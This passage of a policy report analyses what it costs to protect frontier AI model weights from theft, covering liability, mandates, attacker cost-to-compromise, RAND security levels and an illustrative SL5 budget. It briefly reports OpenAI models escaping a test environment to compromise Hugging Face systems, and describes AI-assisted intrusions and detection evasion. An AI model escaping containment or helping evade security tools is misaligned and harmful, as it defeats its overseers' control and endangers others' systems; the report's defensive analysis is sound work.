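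The strongest reply to the objection is that those future weights may be able to do AI research. A thief who lacks the recipe could then use the stolen model to look for a better recipe. Aschenbrenner feared that such a theft would let China automate its own research and erase any American lead. The internal models in AI Frontiers' account were already increasingly able to do research tasks. The thief would still need chips, so a country with few of them would gain less.

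The objection about speed depends on two numbers that a regulator can try to estimate. Suppose strict security slows American research by 10%, so that the country loses 1.2 months of progress over a year. If a theft would wipe out a lead of seven and a half months, the slowdown is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 16 percentage points. A 50% slowdown would lose six months of progress and have to lower the chance by 80 points, which is impossible if the yearly chance of theft starts at 30%. These figures easily justify a moderate slowdown but not an extreme one.

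The objections therefore justify a much lower estimate of the external loss for a model that A already sells to everyone and that public models will soon match. They justify a much smaller reduction for a new internal model with dangerous abilities, so using a single figure for all of A's weights would be a mistake.

### Who should pay

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, Just Security, 30 November 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The size of the external loss supports having the government decide how much protection is enough. It doesn't settle who should pay, because a government can require security, make companies liable for failures or buy the protection itself.

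Liability would work acceptably for A and badly for B. With α = 0.02, if B had to pay for all the harm up to its $20 billion value, its target would be about $498 million, less than half the socially best $1.19 billion. A is worth $200 billion and could in theory pay for $100 billion of harm, but if the harm were $1 trillion, its target would be $1.68 billion instead of the socially best $3.84 billion. These figures overstate how well liability would work, because a theft that harmful would reduce the company's value before any court ruled, and victims would have to discover the theft, trace their losses to the stolen model and prove the developer careless. If they succeeded one time in ten, A's expected bill for $100 billion of harm would be $10 billion, and its target would also be about $498 million.

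Penalties work better when they don't depend on anyone discovering a theft. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government define hazard levels, that independent examiners work inside the companies, and that companies that hide known risks face real consequences. An examiner can prove that a developer concealed a failed security test much more easily than a victim can prove where an attacker got a model.

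A mandate directly addresses the problem of competition, because rivals have to bear similar costs. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compared four approaches for AI. It concluded that government-enforced standards offer the best chance of stopping attacks by states but impose the heaviest burden. If the government instead makes good security a condition of selling to federal agencies, developers can avoid the rules by giving up those sales. Industry-run certification creates even weaker incentives, and self-regulation leaves protection uneven.

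Mitch and colleagues also want requirements to fit both a company's risk and its capacity. These conflict for B, because its weights are as dangerous as A's but the $1.19 billion target is twelve times its revenue. If a regulator lowered the requirement to suit B's size, thieves would target B instead. B's investors already pay for $3 billion of compute a year, so it would be reasonable to require that they pay for security as well or that B train a less dangerous model.

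Some developers have asked for security rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers, and the companies that host and run models, to secure the systems they control. OpenAI had learned how a failure can hurt others when its models escaped their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a separate AI company. It also has a commercial interest in such rules, since a large company can meet a fixed cost more easily than a small rival.

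Public money makes most sense for work that helps every developer or that only a state can do. Brundage suggests government support for sealed chips that keep weights encrypted while a model runs, and for free, well-documented designs that let staff use a model without being able to copy it. If one company paid for this research, its competitors would share the benefit, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that the government share intelligence and security expertise with companies. Feith, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, argues that security agencies must extend their work from government laboratories to the private companies that now own much of the country's strategic technology.

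The largest item would be data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. Nevo proposes that the government own and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does its national laboratories, and puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who judged that even a private crash programme would probably fail to stop China from stealing the weights if that were its top priority. The expert thought that only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%.

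Paying developers for all security spending beyond their private target would be a poor use of public money. With α = 0.02, the subsidy would be about $900 million a year for A and $1.03 billion for B. B would receive ten times its revenue for creating a hazard it could not afford to guard, and both companies would have a reason to understate their private losses. It would be better to make developers pay for guarding their own copies and to use taxes to fund research, counterintelligence and shared facilities.

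A government can learn what protection costs before it commits tens of billions. Rosen and Covino recommend a small pilot with industry, in which a secure facility would run models under advanced protection to test whether this is feasible and how much it costs. If hired attackers then used a state's methods to try to steal the weights, the results would also help narrow the range for α. Across that range, Developer A's figure varies from $1.23 billion to $7.8 billion a year.

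## Estimate what it would cost an attacker to steal the weights

Developer A's target varies so widely because nobody knows how much protection a dollar buys against a state. An auditor can avoid part of that problem by using the last of the four yardsticks, cost to the attacker. The auditor would estimate the cost to compromise, which is the least money, time and skill an attacker needs for a given chance of success.

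In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by the cost to break it, so that buyers could tell secure products from insecure ones. He suggested estimating that cost from the market price of the system's next unknown flaw. A company would offer a reward for a new flaw and raise the reward until somebody claimed it. If nobody comes forward at $50,000 but somebody does at $60,000, outsiders can probably find a flaw for about $60,000.

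### Why the cheapest route sets the cost

An attacker needs only one way to reach the weights and will prefer the cheapest. Suppose there are three routes to Developer A's weights. The table shows how much an attacker would have to spend on each route for a 20% chance of success.

| Cost to the attacker, $ million | Now | After A strengthens its network | After A tightens staff access instead |
|---|---|---|---|
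| Through the network from outside | 40 | 400 | 40 |
| Through a supplier | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Through an employee | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Cost to compromise | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Making the network ten times as expensive to attack doesn't raise the cost to compromise, because the thief would approach an employee anyway. Tighter staff access makes the employee route four times as expensive, but the cost to compromise rises only to $8 million, because the supplier is now the cheapest route. Spending more on staff controls then won't raise that cost further until A secures the supplier route.

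Real developers have to defend against many more kinds of attack. RAND lists 38 in nine categories, which range from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and warns that strong security against one category does not protect against the others.

An attacker's costs add up across the defences on a single route. A thief with a stolen password who must also get past a control on copying large files has to pay for both steps. A second layer on the cheapest route is therefore worth more than excellent protection on a route nobody would choose.

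Thieves who don't know which route is cheapest will spend more than the minimum, but a developer shouldn't rely on that. Former employees know where the weak points are, and a thief who fails on one route learns something for the next attempt.

Developer B could even be safer than A on a much smaller budget, because it has 400 employees to A's 5,000, and probably fewer suppliers and copies of its weights. If ten people at B can access the weights and 500 at A can, a spy looking for a willing employee has fifty times as many candidates at A.

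### When an attack pays

A thief who weighs costs against gains will attack when the chance of success, *p*, times the value of the prize, *V*, exceeds the cost, *C*:

*p* × *V* > *C*

A thief who values the weights at $5 billion will pay up to $1 billion for an attempt with a 20% chance of success. To deter this thief by price alone, the developer must make an attempt with those odds cost more than $1 billion.

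Attacks with a small chance of success must also be expensive. If the weights are worth $5 billion to an attacker, a 1% chance of stealing them is worth $50 million, so a $10 million attack would be profitable on average. It would become unprofitable only if its chance of success were below 0.2%. For a $1 million attack, the threshold is 0.02%, and it is hard to see how any developer could demonstrate that the chance is that low.

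Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 40%. An auditor with an estimate for a single attack therefore also needs to ask how many groups are likely to try, and how often.

The threat of punishment raises the cost of an attack. Suppose a rival company thinks there is a 30% chance that investigators will catch it, and that being caught would cost it $2 billion in fines and lost business. The expected loss is $600 million, so the most it would pay for the attack falls from $1 billion to $400 million. Legal punishment is much less of a threat to foreign intelligence services.

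### Whether states count the cost

According to RAND, even the most advanced states rarely carry out their most highly resourced operations. States ration these operations because skilled people are scarce and a secret software flaw loses most of its value once a victim notices it and the maker fixes it. A state therefore has some reason to avoid a well-defended target, especially if Developer B has an equally good model behind weaker defences.

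But cost deters states less than the formula suggests, partly because they can gain so much from a theft. If a theft would erase a lead worth $63 billion, the lower of the two estimates from export controls, a 20% chance of success is worth $12.6 billion.

An attack also costs a state less than the price of its tools suggests. RAND criticises the common practice of pricing an attack by what its tools would cost to buy or develop, for example $500,000 for a way into the Chrome browser. States build such tools in advance and use them many times. Suppose a state has already spent $50 million on tools for other targets, and using them against Developer A takes $500,000 of staff time. An auditor who priced the attack at $50 million would overstate its cost to the state a hundredfold.

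A state's resources are still limited, and those limits may matter more than what it is willing to pay. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, while North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million. A $1 billion operation would take more than a quarter of that $3.7 billion and exceed North Korea's entire alleged spending.

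A thief gives up when the theft would cost more than the attempt is worth or more than the thief can raise. For a criminal gang that could sell the weights for $100 million, a 20% chance of success is worth $20 million, but if the gang can raise only $1 million, any defence that costs more than that to beat will stop it. A state with $12.6 billion to gain will commit all the resources it can to one operation. Raising the cost from $10 million to $100 million may not deter it, so the developer needs defences that the state is unable to beat.

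Even with a billion dollars, a gang could not buy some of those abilities, such as a state's power to intercept communications, protect its agents from prosecution and order companies on its territory to cooperate. The developer has to ask what it would do if the attacker had each of these powers. States already seem to treat the largest companies as major targets. The head of the intelligence firm Strider says that they go after Big Tech "in the same way" as countries (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

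### Five classes of attacker and five levels of defence

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the resources they can put into one operation. It matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop attackers of that capacity.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
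| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it, and the top two also have state infrastructure and powers. An OC4 operation has 100 people for a year and a budget of $100,000 per person. That is a sixth of what one security employee costs Developer A, so other parts of the state must supply much of what these people use.

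An OC5 operation's budget happens to equal the $1 billion that the thief with a $5 billion prize would pay. For weights of that value, SL5, the level meant to defeat the strongest attackers, is therefore also about the level at which an attack stops being worthwhile. If the weights are worth only $50 million to any thief, a 20% chance of stealing them is worth $10 million, and SL4 should be enough.

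A developer might still lose its weights at any of these levels, including SL5. Systems at the lower four levels should probably stop most operations of the matching class. RAND describes SL5 more cautiously, as a system that could plausibly stop most top-priority operations.

### How firm these judgements are

RAND divided a continuous scale into classes with the help of experts, rather than calculating the boundaries from the cost of past thefts. Its 32 interviewees included 14 senior staff of leading AI companies, eight of whom worked in security, and six government specialists in information security. Only two of the 32 were experts on insider threats.

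The experts rated the feasibility of each of the 38 kinds of attack for each class from 1 to 5. RAND then showed them the provisional scores, asked for corrections and held in-person workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. Some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are a rough centre of opinion, not an average. RAND overruled experts only when documented cases contradicted them.

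RAND used these scores to help set the security levels. If a kind of attack was feasible for OC4 but not for OC3, RAND put the measures against it in SL4. Eight of the 38 kinds of attack were feasible only for the top two classes. RAND then adjusted the levels with the experts, because measures interact and a good defence needs several layers in case one fails.

The scores are based on an average technology company with ordinary protection, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even when more steps remain. They therefore don't measure the chance that a state would steal Developer A's weights. An auditor needs evidence about A's own defences to turn the classes into a cost to compromise.

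The experts agreed far more about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5, and more about ordinary hacking than about attacks through physical access, suppliers or recruited employees. The ratings are therefore least certain for the attackers who matter most to a developer with a strategic AI asset.

If the scores are wrong, they probably understate the danger. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also expects capable attackers to have methods that outside experts have not discovered.

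### Ways to measure the cost

The most direct method is to hire attackers, called a red team, to try to steal the weights. If a team succeeds with $2 million and four months, the cost to compromise was at most about that much. The test covers the whole route to the weights, including undocumented mistakes such as an old copy on a forgotten server.

A failed test is much weaker evidence than a successful one. A red team with a 20% chance of success on each test will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and an auditor would need 14 straight failures before the chance of such a run fell below 5%. Few developers will pay for that many tests. Red teams also have to obey the law, unlike a foreign state's agents.

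Auditors can also measure time to compromise, the working hours attackers need to break in. Safe makers have long used a similar measure, the minutes a safe resists a skilled person with tools. In *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior* (1997), Jonsson and Olovsson let students attack a computer system and recorded how long they worked. Once the students had learned the basics, the time between successful intrusions roughly followed an exponential distribution, which means their chance of success in the next hour did not depend on how long they had already been trying.

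If the time to success follows an exponential distribution, the chance of success after *t* hours is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the average time. If the average is 200 hours, an attacker reaches a 20% chance after about 45 hours. At $300 an hour, success costs $60,000 on average, but a 20% chance costs about $13,000. A report that gives only the average time would therefore overstate the cost more than fourfold for an attacker who will accept a 20% chance.

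The hours an attack takes are easy to record, but hours measured for one attacker are hard to apply to another. The time students take to break into an ordinary system is a poor guide to how long a state agency would take if it spent a year preparing before touching the target. Measurements also go out of date when attackers get better tools.

Exploit prices come from brokers and governments that buy ways to use software flaws. They show what a buyer without its own researchers would have to pay, and a falling price may mean that a product has become easier to attack. But exploiting a browser flaw is only one step towards stealing the weights. Nobody quotes a price for exploits in the software a developer wrote for its own use, and a state that already has a stock of exploits doesn't pay the market price.

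Bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws, are the closest thing to Schechter's proposal. They help find flaws but give a poor estimate of what an attack would cost, as a case at OpenAI shows. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron combined two flaws, took over several OpenAI employees' accounts and reached an internal code repository, all in under 72 hours. They reported the flaws and stopped. OpenAI paid them $6,500 for the flaw in its own systems, according to The Hacker News (2026).

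Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* that the researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI use. Three people working for three days at the rate Developer A pays its security staff would add about $22,000, bringing the total to about $25,000, nearly four times the reward. A hostile buyer might have paid far more for the access. The reward is therefore not a good guide to the cost of the work or the value of the access.

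Bounties can also go to people who exploit the flaws they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted.

### What the measurements miss about insiders

RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, but none of these methods deals well with them. A red team may test whether staff open a suspicious message, but it will rarely offer a researcher $3 million to steal the weights. Time to compromise is almost meaningless for someone who already has access, and brokers' price lists cover software flaws, not bribes to employees.

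Insiders include people employed by other companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider told Anthropic about it in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, but a test limited to Anthropic's own staff and buildings might never have found the route.

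An auditor can still get some idea of the danger by counting the people who could copy the weights without help. Suppose 50 people at Developer A can, and each has a 0.5% chance of being willing to help a spy. The chance that at least one is willing is about 22%. If Developer A changes its systems so that any export needs two of these people, the chance that at least two are willing is under 3%.

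The 0.5% is a guess, and the calculation assumes that the 50 people are independent. A state that places one agent may well place a second, or may threaten two people at once. Even so, an auditor can check how many people have access, and reducing that number from 50 to ten makes it harder to recruit an insider, whatever the true percentage is.

### How AI makes attacks cheaper

Much of the cost of an attack is paying skilled people to study the target, write tools, search for flaws and sort through stolen files. When AI does part of this work, the same attack needs fewer people and less time, so the attacker can afford to try more targets.

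Hacktron's researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They stayed within OC2's $10,000 budget and spent nine working days between them, less than the several weeks that class allows. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) treats the case as evidence that AI is quickly making sophisticated hacking easier. That is probably right, but nobody repeated the attack without AI to see how much longer it would take. The researchers were also professionals, and they reached code rather than weights, so the case gives no estimate of the cost of stealing a model.

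Anthropic's threat report describes cases involving criminals and spies between December 2025 and August 2026. In one campaign, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting access credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic concludes that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individual attackers.

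Detection used to raise an attacker's costs, because once defenders recognised a tool, its makers had to write another. According to Anthropic, a group that it links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products recognised its tools and rebuild the tools until they went undetected. This sharply reduced the attackers' cost of responding to each new detection method, which the defenders still had to pay for.

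Some attackers don't pay for the AI they use. Anthropic found that criminals had stolen a key to its models from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An estimate of an attack's cost may therefore be too high if it includes the price of AI use.

The report is limited evidence about cost because Anthropic chose its most notable cases, saw only what people did with its own models, and did not compare the attackers' total spending with what they would have spent before. But the malicious activity it found in these hacking cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos. As stronger models spread, attackers are likely to get more help than these cases show.

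Other reports describe attackers hitting many targets quickly. *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, cites a New York Times report that suspected Chinese hackers used an AI tool called Artex to enter networks at several American agencies. The tool can automate attacks and move rapidly from one organisation to the next. Reuters could not verify the report.

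If attacks get cheaper, a fixed security budget buys less protection each year. The table assumes that the cost of a given attack halves every year, and that α, the protection each dollar buys in the Gordon–Loeb model, halves with it. The starting values are a $10 million attack, $570 million of security spending by A, α = 0.02, and a 30% chance of theft if A spends nothing.

| Years from now | Cost of the same attack, $ million | Yearly chance of theft if A still spends $570 million | Spending that keeps the chance at 2.4%, $ million |
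|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.4% | 570 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.5% | 1,140 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.8% | 2,280 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 12.4% | 4,560 |

If costs halve at the assumed rate, an attack that once needed the whole budget of an OC4 operation would, after three years, cost only slightly more than a crime syndicate's budget. The true rate could be slower or faster, and it will differ between routes. AI helps much more with finding software flaws than with getting a person into a guarded building, so the cheapest route may change even if the developer does nothing.

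AI also helps defenders, which the table leaves out. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after Hacktron's report. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a surge of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, and thinks it brought more people and resources into repairing the internet's software. Spies can't use a flaw once it has been repaired, so in the long run AI could make well-maintained software more expensive to attack.

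The danger is greatest while attackers can find flaws faster than defenders repair them. In August 2026, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026). A developer that leaves last year's defences unchanged will fall behind attackers, but one that uses AI to find flaws in its own systems and repairs them promptly may be able to keep up without doubling its budget every year.

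### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The rating that placed both companies at or just below SL3 comes from a Financial Times article of 4 December 2026. A Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts leading AI companies at roughly SL3.

A developer at SL3 should stop most operations in which the attacker has ten people and $1 million, but it can't be expected to stop a state agency that assigns 100 people and $10 million. A thief who values the weights at $5 billion and has a 20% chance of getting them would pay up to $1 billion for the attempt, which is 100 times the agency's budget. On these figures, the cost would not deter a state that wanted either company's best model.

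Anthropic disputed how the article described the assessments. Faisal reports that the company told the newspaper RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is fair, because an outsider can't see how a company stores its weights or who may copy them. But the true security level could be lower or higher than RAND's assessments, and Anthropic has not published a rating by anyone with access.

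Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 supports the main point. According to Faisal, the company wrote that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It treated sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer met the necessary standard and that it was investing heavily to reach it. An admission against the company's interest is better evidence than an anonymous rating, although it doesn't settle whether Anthropic is at SL3 or slightly below.

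Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies' spending on security doesn't match what they say about the risks of AI. She told the Financial Times that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (reported in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Neither the rating nor her remark includes a spending figure, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap is due to money.

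Some of it probably comes from how the companies choose to work. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and restrict what employees can access. Mehta notes that these measures could slow the development of new models. A developer could double its security budget and still be at SL3 if it would not accept that delay.

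## Cost the defences needed against a chosen attacker

A developer can estimate the cost of moving from the third security level to the fifth by listing what it would have to build, buy and give up. The budget then follows from that estimate. A board that instead sets the budget as a share of revenue or compute finds out only later, if at all, which attackers the developer can stop.

### From an attacker to a budget

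The developer chooses the strongest attacker it has to stop. It lists the controls that would stop that attacker on every route of attack and prices each one, separating one-off costs, such as a shielded building, from costs that return every year, such as guards. Then it adds the compute and working time that the controls will take from research, and sets a date by which everything must work. Some controls take years to build, so without a date a developer can approve enough money and still be unprotected when it trains the model.

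The choice of attacker strongly affects the result, and experts disagree about it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that can fully automate, or greatly speed up, the work of large research teams. Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, cites the case of a developer approaching fully automated AI research as a main reason for SL5. RAND's classes put the attacker's budget at $10 million for SL4 and $1 billion for SL5. Anthropic also wants security to match the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime. As long as no such regime binds the leading states, the task force's choice seems to fit that aim better.

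### What the SL5 Standard covers

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the task force has published a draft list of controls against the strongest attackers (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It drew on a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force thanks OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse the text.

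The draft covers model weights, research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into a model, and the answers that come out. It aims to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft. It leaves controls aimed specifically at a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems for a later version.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as a supplement to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency, and tightened controls in ten of the catalogue's families. The standard gives no costs, so the last column of the table is only a judgement about where the money would go.

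| Control family | Example from the draft | Main source of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights | Staff time |
| Configuration management | Only approved software runs next to the weights | Engineering, slower experiments |
| Identification and authentication | Chips prove their identity before they exchange data | Chip design |
| Physical and environmental protection | Double-door entrances, shielding against leaked radio signals | Buildings |
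| Programme management | A team that looks for disloyal insiders | Staff |
| Personnel security | Five tiers of vetting, with repeat checks every 13 to 18 months | Staff, slower hiring |
| System and services acquisition | Contracts that require security features from chip makers | Chip design |
| Supply chain risk management | Inspection of parts for tampering | Inspection, dearer parts |
| System and communications protection | No connection to outside networks | Separate networks, lost convenience |
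| System and information integrity | Checks on the software built into each chip | Engineering |

The draft contains only measures with long lead times. A developer would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards, so a budget that covered only the draft's measures would be too low.

The weights stay in what the standard calls Weight Enclaves, small isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Hardware on the boundary limits how much data can leave, and Thiergart and colleagues let each developer set the limit. If a model file is 2 terabytes and the developer wants a theft through this channel to take at least a year, it would have to cap outgoing data at about 5.5 gigabytes a day, which still leaves room for roughly 900 million words of text. The cap slows a theft even if nobody notices it, but it can't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the standard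 also requires guards and a rule that nobody works alone.

Because the protected network is isolated from outside connections, a developer can't sell access to a model on it over the internet. In 2025 Thiergart still considered it an open question whether anyone could run models for users at SL5. The 2026 draft allows internal use, on the reasoning that a model that can automate research will earn its owner more in the laboratory than from customers. Developer A could still sell less dangerous models from ordinary data centres. But if its best-selling model needed SL5, the lost sales could easily exceed every other cost of security.

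Isolation also makes it harder to spread training over several sites. Any data above the transfer cap has to be physically carried on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make such training infeasible. A developer that already has its chips in one place would lose little, while one with five smaller sites might have to rebuild.

### Why it starts with buildings, chips and people

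The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It began with the measures that nobody can add at short notice.

Work on buildings comes early because shielding has to go into the walls. The draft borrows from the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secret material. Those rules require the walls, floor and ceiling to form one continuous barrier, generally forbid windows, and bar staff from bringing in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

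Chips take longer to change because a chip maker has to include security features before it sends the final design to the factory. A developer that asks for them once the chips are on sale is too late. Thiergart and colleagues find that current products fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the protection of data in memory depends on the computer's main processor, when the AI chip should control it by itself. Chip makers also generally don't promise protection against physical attacks on the chip.

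Vetting staff is slow as well. People can use the protected network only from inside one of the shielded areas, and only those in the highest of the five vetting tiers may enter without an escort. Suppose A wants 500 of its 2,000 engineers to work there and can vet 20 people a month at that level. Vetting them all would take just over two years.

A developer that wants to reach SL5 by the end of 2028 has about two years from December 2026. The task force allows six months for switching the defences on, so the developer would have to finish preparing in 18 months. If a chip with the right features takes three years from the first talks to delivery, a developer that starts in January 2027 will get it in January 2030, after the target date. Doubling the budget wouldn't help much, because the chip maker would still have to design, test and manufacture the chip.

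### What anyone has said about the price

Nobody has published a full cost estimate for SL5. The only dollar figure in the standard is the attacker's budget of up to $1 billion.

Nevo proposes a national sprint of two to three years, led from the White House, to make SL5 available to companies and government agencies. It would cover hardware, software, staff, facilities and shared services such as threat intelligence. Work on the facilities would begin with a feasibility study, followed by small pilot sites that can run finished models but not train new ones. Full-scale data centres would come next, and Nevo puts their cost at tens of billions of dollars.

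A board can't put that whole figure in its security budget, because a full-scale AI data centre would cost billions even without special protection, and Nevo does not break the figure down. The board needs the difference in cost between a secure data centre and an ordinary one of the same size. If a secure site costs $30 billion and a tenth of that is for security, the extra cost is $3 billion. The tenth is a guess, and only a design or a pilot could provide a better estimate.

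### An illustrative budget for the two developers

The budget below uses invented prices to show how the calculation works. The direct costs are the same for both developers, assuming each needs one well-protected site, a similar team and similar chips.

| Direct cost of SL5, $ million | One-off cost | Years of use | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded buildings and enclaves | 800 | 10 | 80 |
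| Security features in chips and network equipment | 300 | 3 | 100 |
| Rewriting and checking software near the weights | 180 | 3 | 60 |
| 250 security staff | – | – | 150 |
| Guards, vetting and monitoring | – | – | 50 |
| Inspection of suppliers and parts | – | – | 20 |
| Tools and hired attackers | – | – | 40 |
| Total | 1,280 | – | 500 |

Dividing each one-off cost by its years of use gives $240 million a year. The yearly costs add $260 million, for a total of $500 million a year. The developer also loses compute to encryption and isolation. A 5% loss would cost A $600 million a year and B $150 million.

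| $ million a year | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | 500 | 500 |
| Compute lost (5%) | 600 | 150 |
| Total | 1,100 | 650 |
| Share of revenue | 5.5% | 650% |

Developer A would need to spend $1.1 billion a year on security, nearly double the $570 million it spends now. Developer B would need to spend $650 million, six and a half times its revenue. A has 200 times B's revenue but would need only 1.7 times B's security budget, because most of the defences cost the same regardless of a developer's revenue.

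Each developer needs $1.28 billion in cash before the defences work at all, which the yearly figures don't show. That is about 6% of a year's revenue for A. For B it is almost 13 years' revenue, or 43% of its yearly spending on compute, so its investors would have to agree to the cost in advance.

Changing the assumptions changes the totals less than one might expect. If the secure buildings cost an extra $3 billion instead of $800 million, direct costs rise to $720 million a year, A's total to $1.32 billion and B's to $870 million. If the compute loss is 10% instead of 5%, A's total is $1.7 billion and B's is $800 million. SL4, a weaker target, would cost A $610 million and B $340 million if it required $250 million in direct costs and 3% of compute.

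An auditor can check this kind of budget line by line. A construction firm can quote a price for the building, and a test run can measure the lost compute. Some costs will stay uncertain because the defence does not exist yet. For example, Thiergart and colleagues want developers to screen all outside data for hidden attacks on their models, but say that the best available methods are not good enough against skilled attackers. A developer can budget for research on the problem, but no amount of funding guarantees that the research will solve it.

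### The cost in time

The $1.1 billion leaves out the cost of slower research, but a rough estimate of that cost helps a board see how much is at stake. If strict controls made every research project take 10% longer and occupy its chips for that extra time, A would use an extra $720 million of research compute a year, and B an extra $285 million. For A, the extra compute would cost more than all the direct costs of SL5.

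Anthropic recently delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the main purpose was to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the company gave up roughly 12% to 23% of such a lead. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay was for security and how much for alignment, and none of the lost time would appear in a security budget.

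### What money can't buy

Trained people are scarce. B would have to hire 250 security staff for a company of 400. If several developers did the same at once, they would compete for the few people who have experience defending against states. Pay might rise by half, which would add $75 million a year to each developer's budget without increasing the number of experts in the short run.

Developers also need help that only governments can give. A private company can interview a candidate's references and search public records, but it can't check the candidate against secret intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, and leave open whether it is good enough. Laws in some places, including California and Illinois, may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff.

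Private companies without American government contracts also cannot obtain the network encryption devices that the National Security Agency (NSA) certifies to its highest standard, or use the government's programme of trusted chip factories. Nevo adds that the government has in the past withheld some of its technology for making equipment tamper-resistant.

A developer also can't fully test its defences on its own. Nevo proposes exercises every three months in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems using secret software flaws, break-ins and deception. A hired team can't legally use all of these methods, so without the state's help a developer may never find out whether its $1.1 billion bought SL5 or something weaker.

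### Whether the highest level is within reach

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Anthropic (2026) cited that judgement when it explained why it had rewritten its safety policy. The company had put its third-level safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but it warned that the strongest measures in its earlier policy might be impossible "without collective action". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, explains that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not meet its requirements in time. The company now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other developers match them, because it might otherwise fall behind.

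This conclusion is plausible, although Anthropic has an interest in it because it excuses the company from a costly promise. Nevo writes that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against a state's top-priority operations. Thiergart said in 2025 that SL5 requires coordination between industry and government, while SL4 and below do not.

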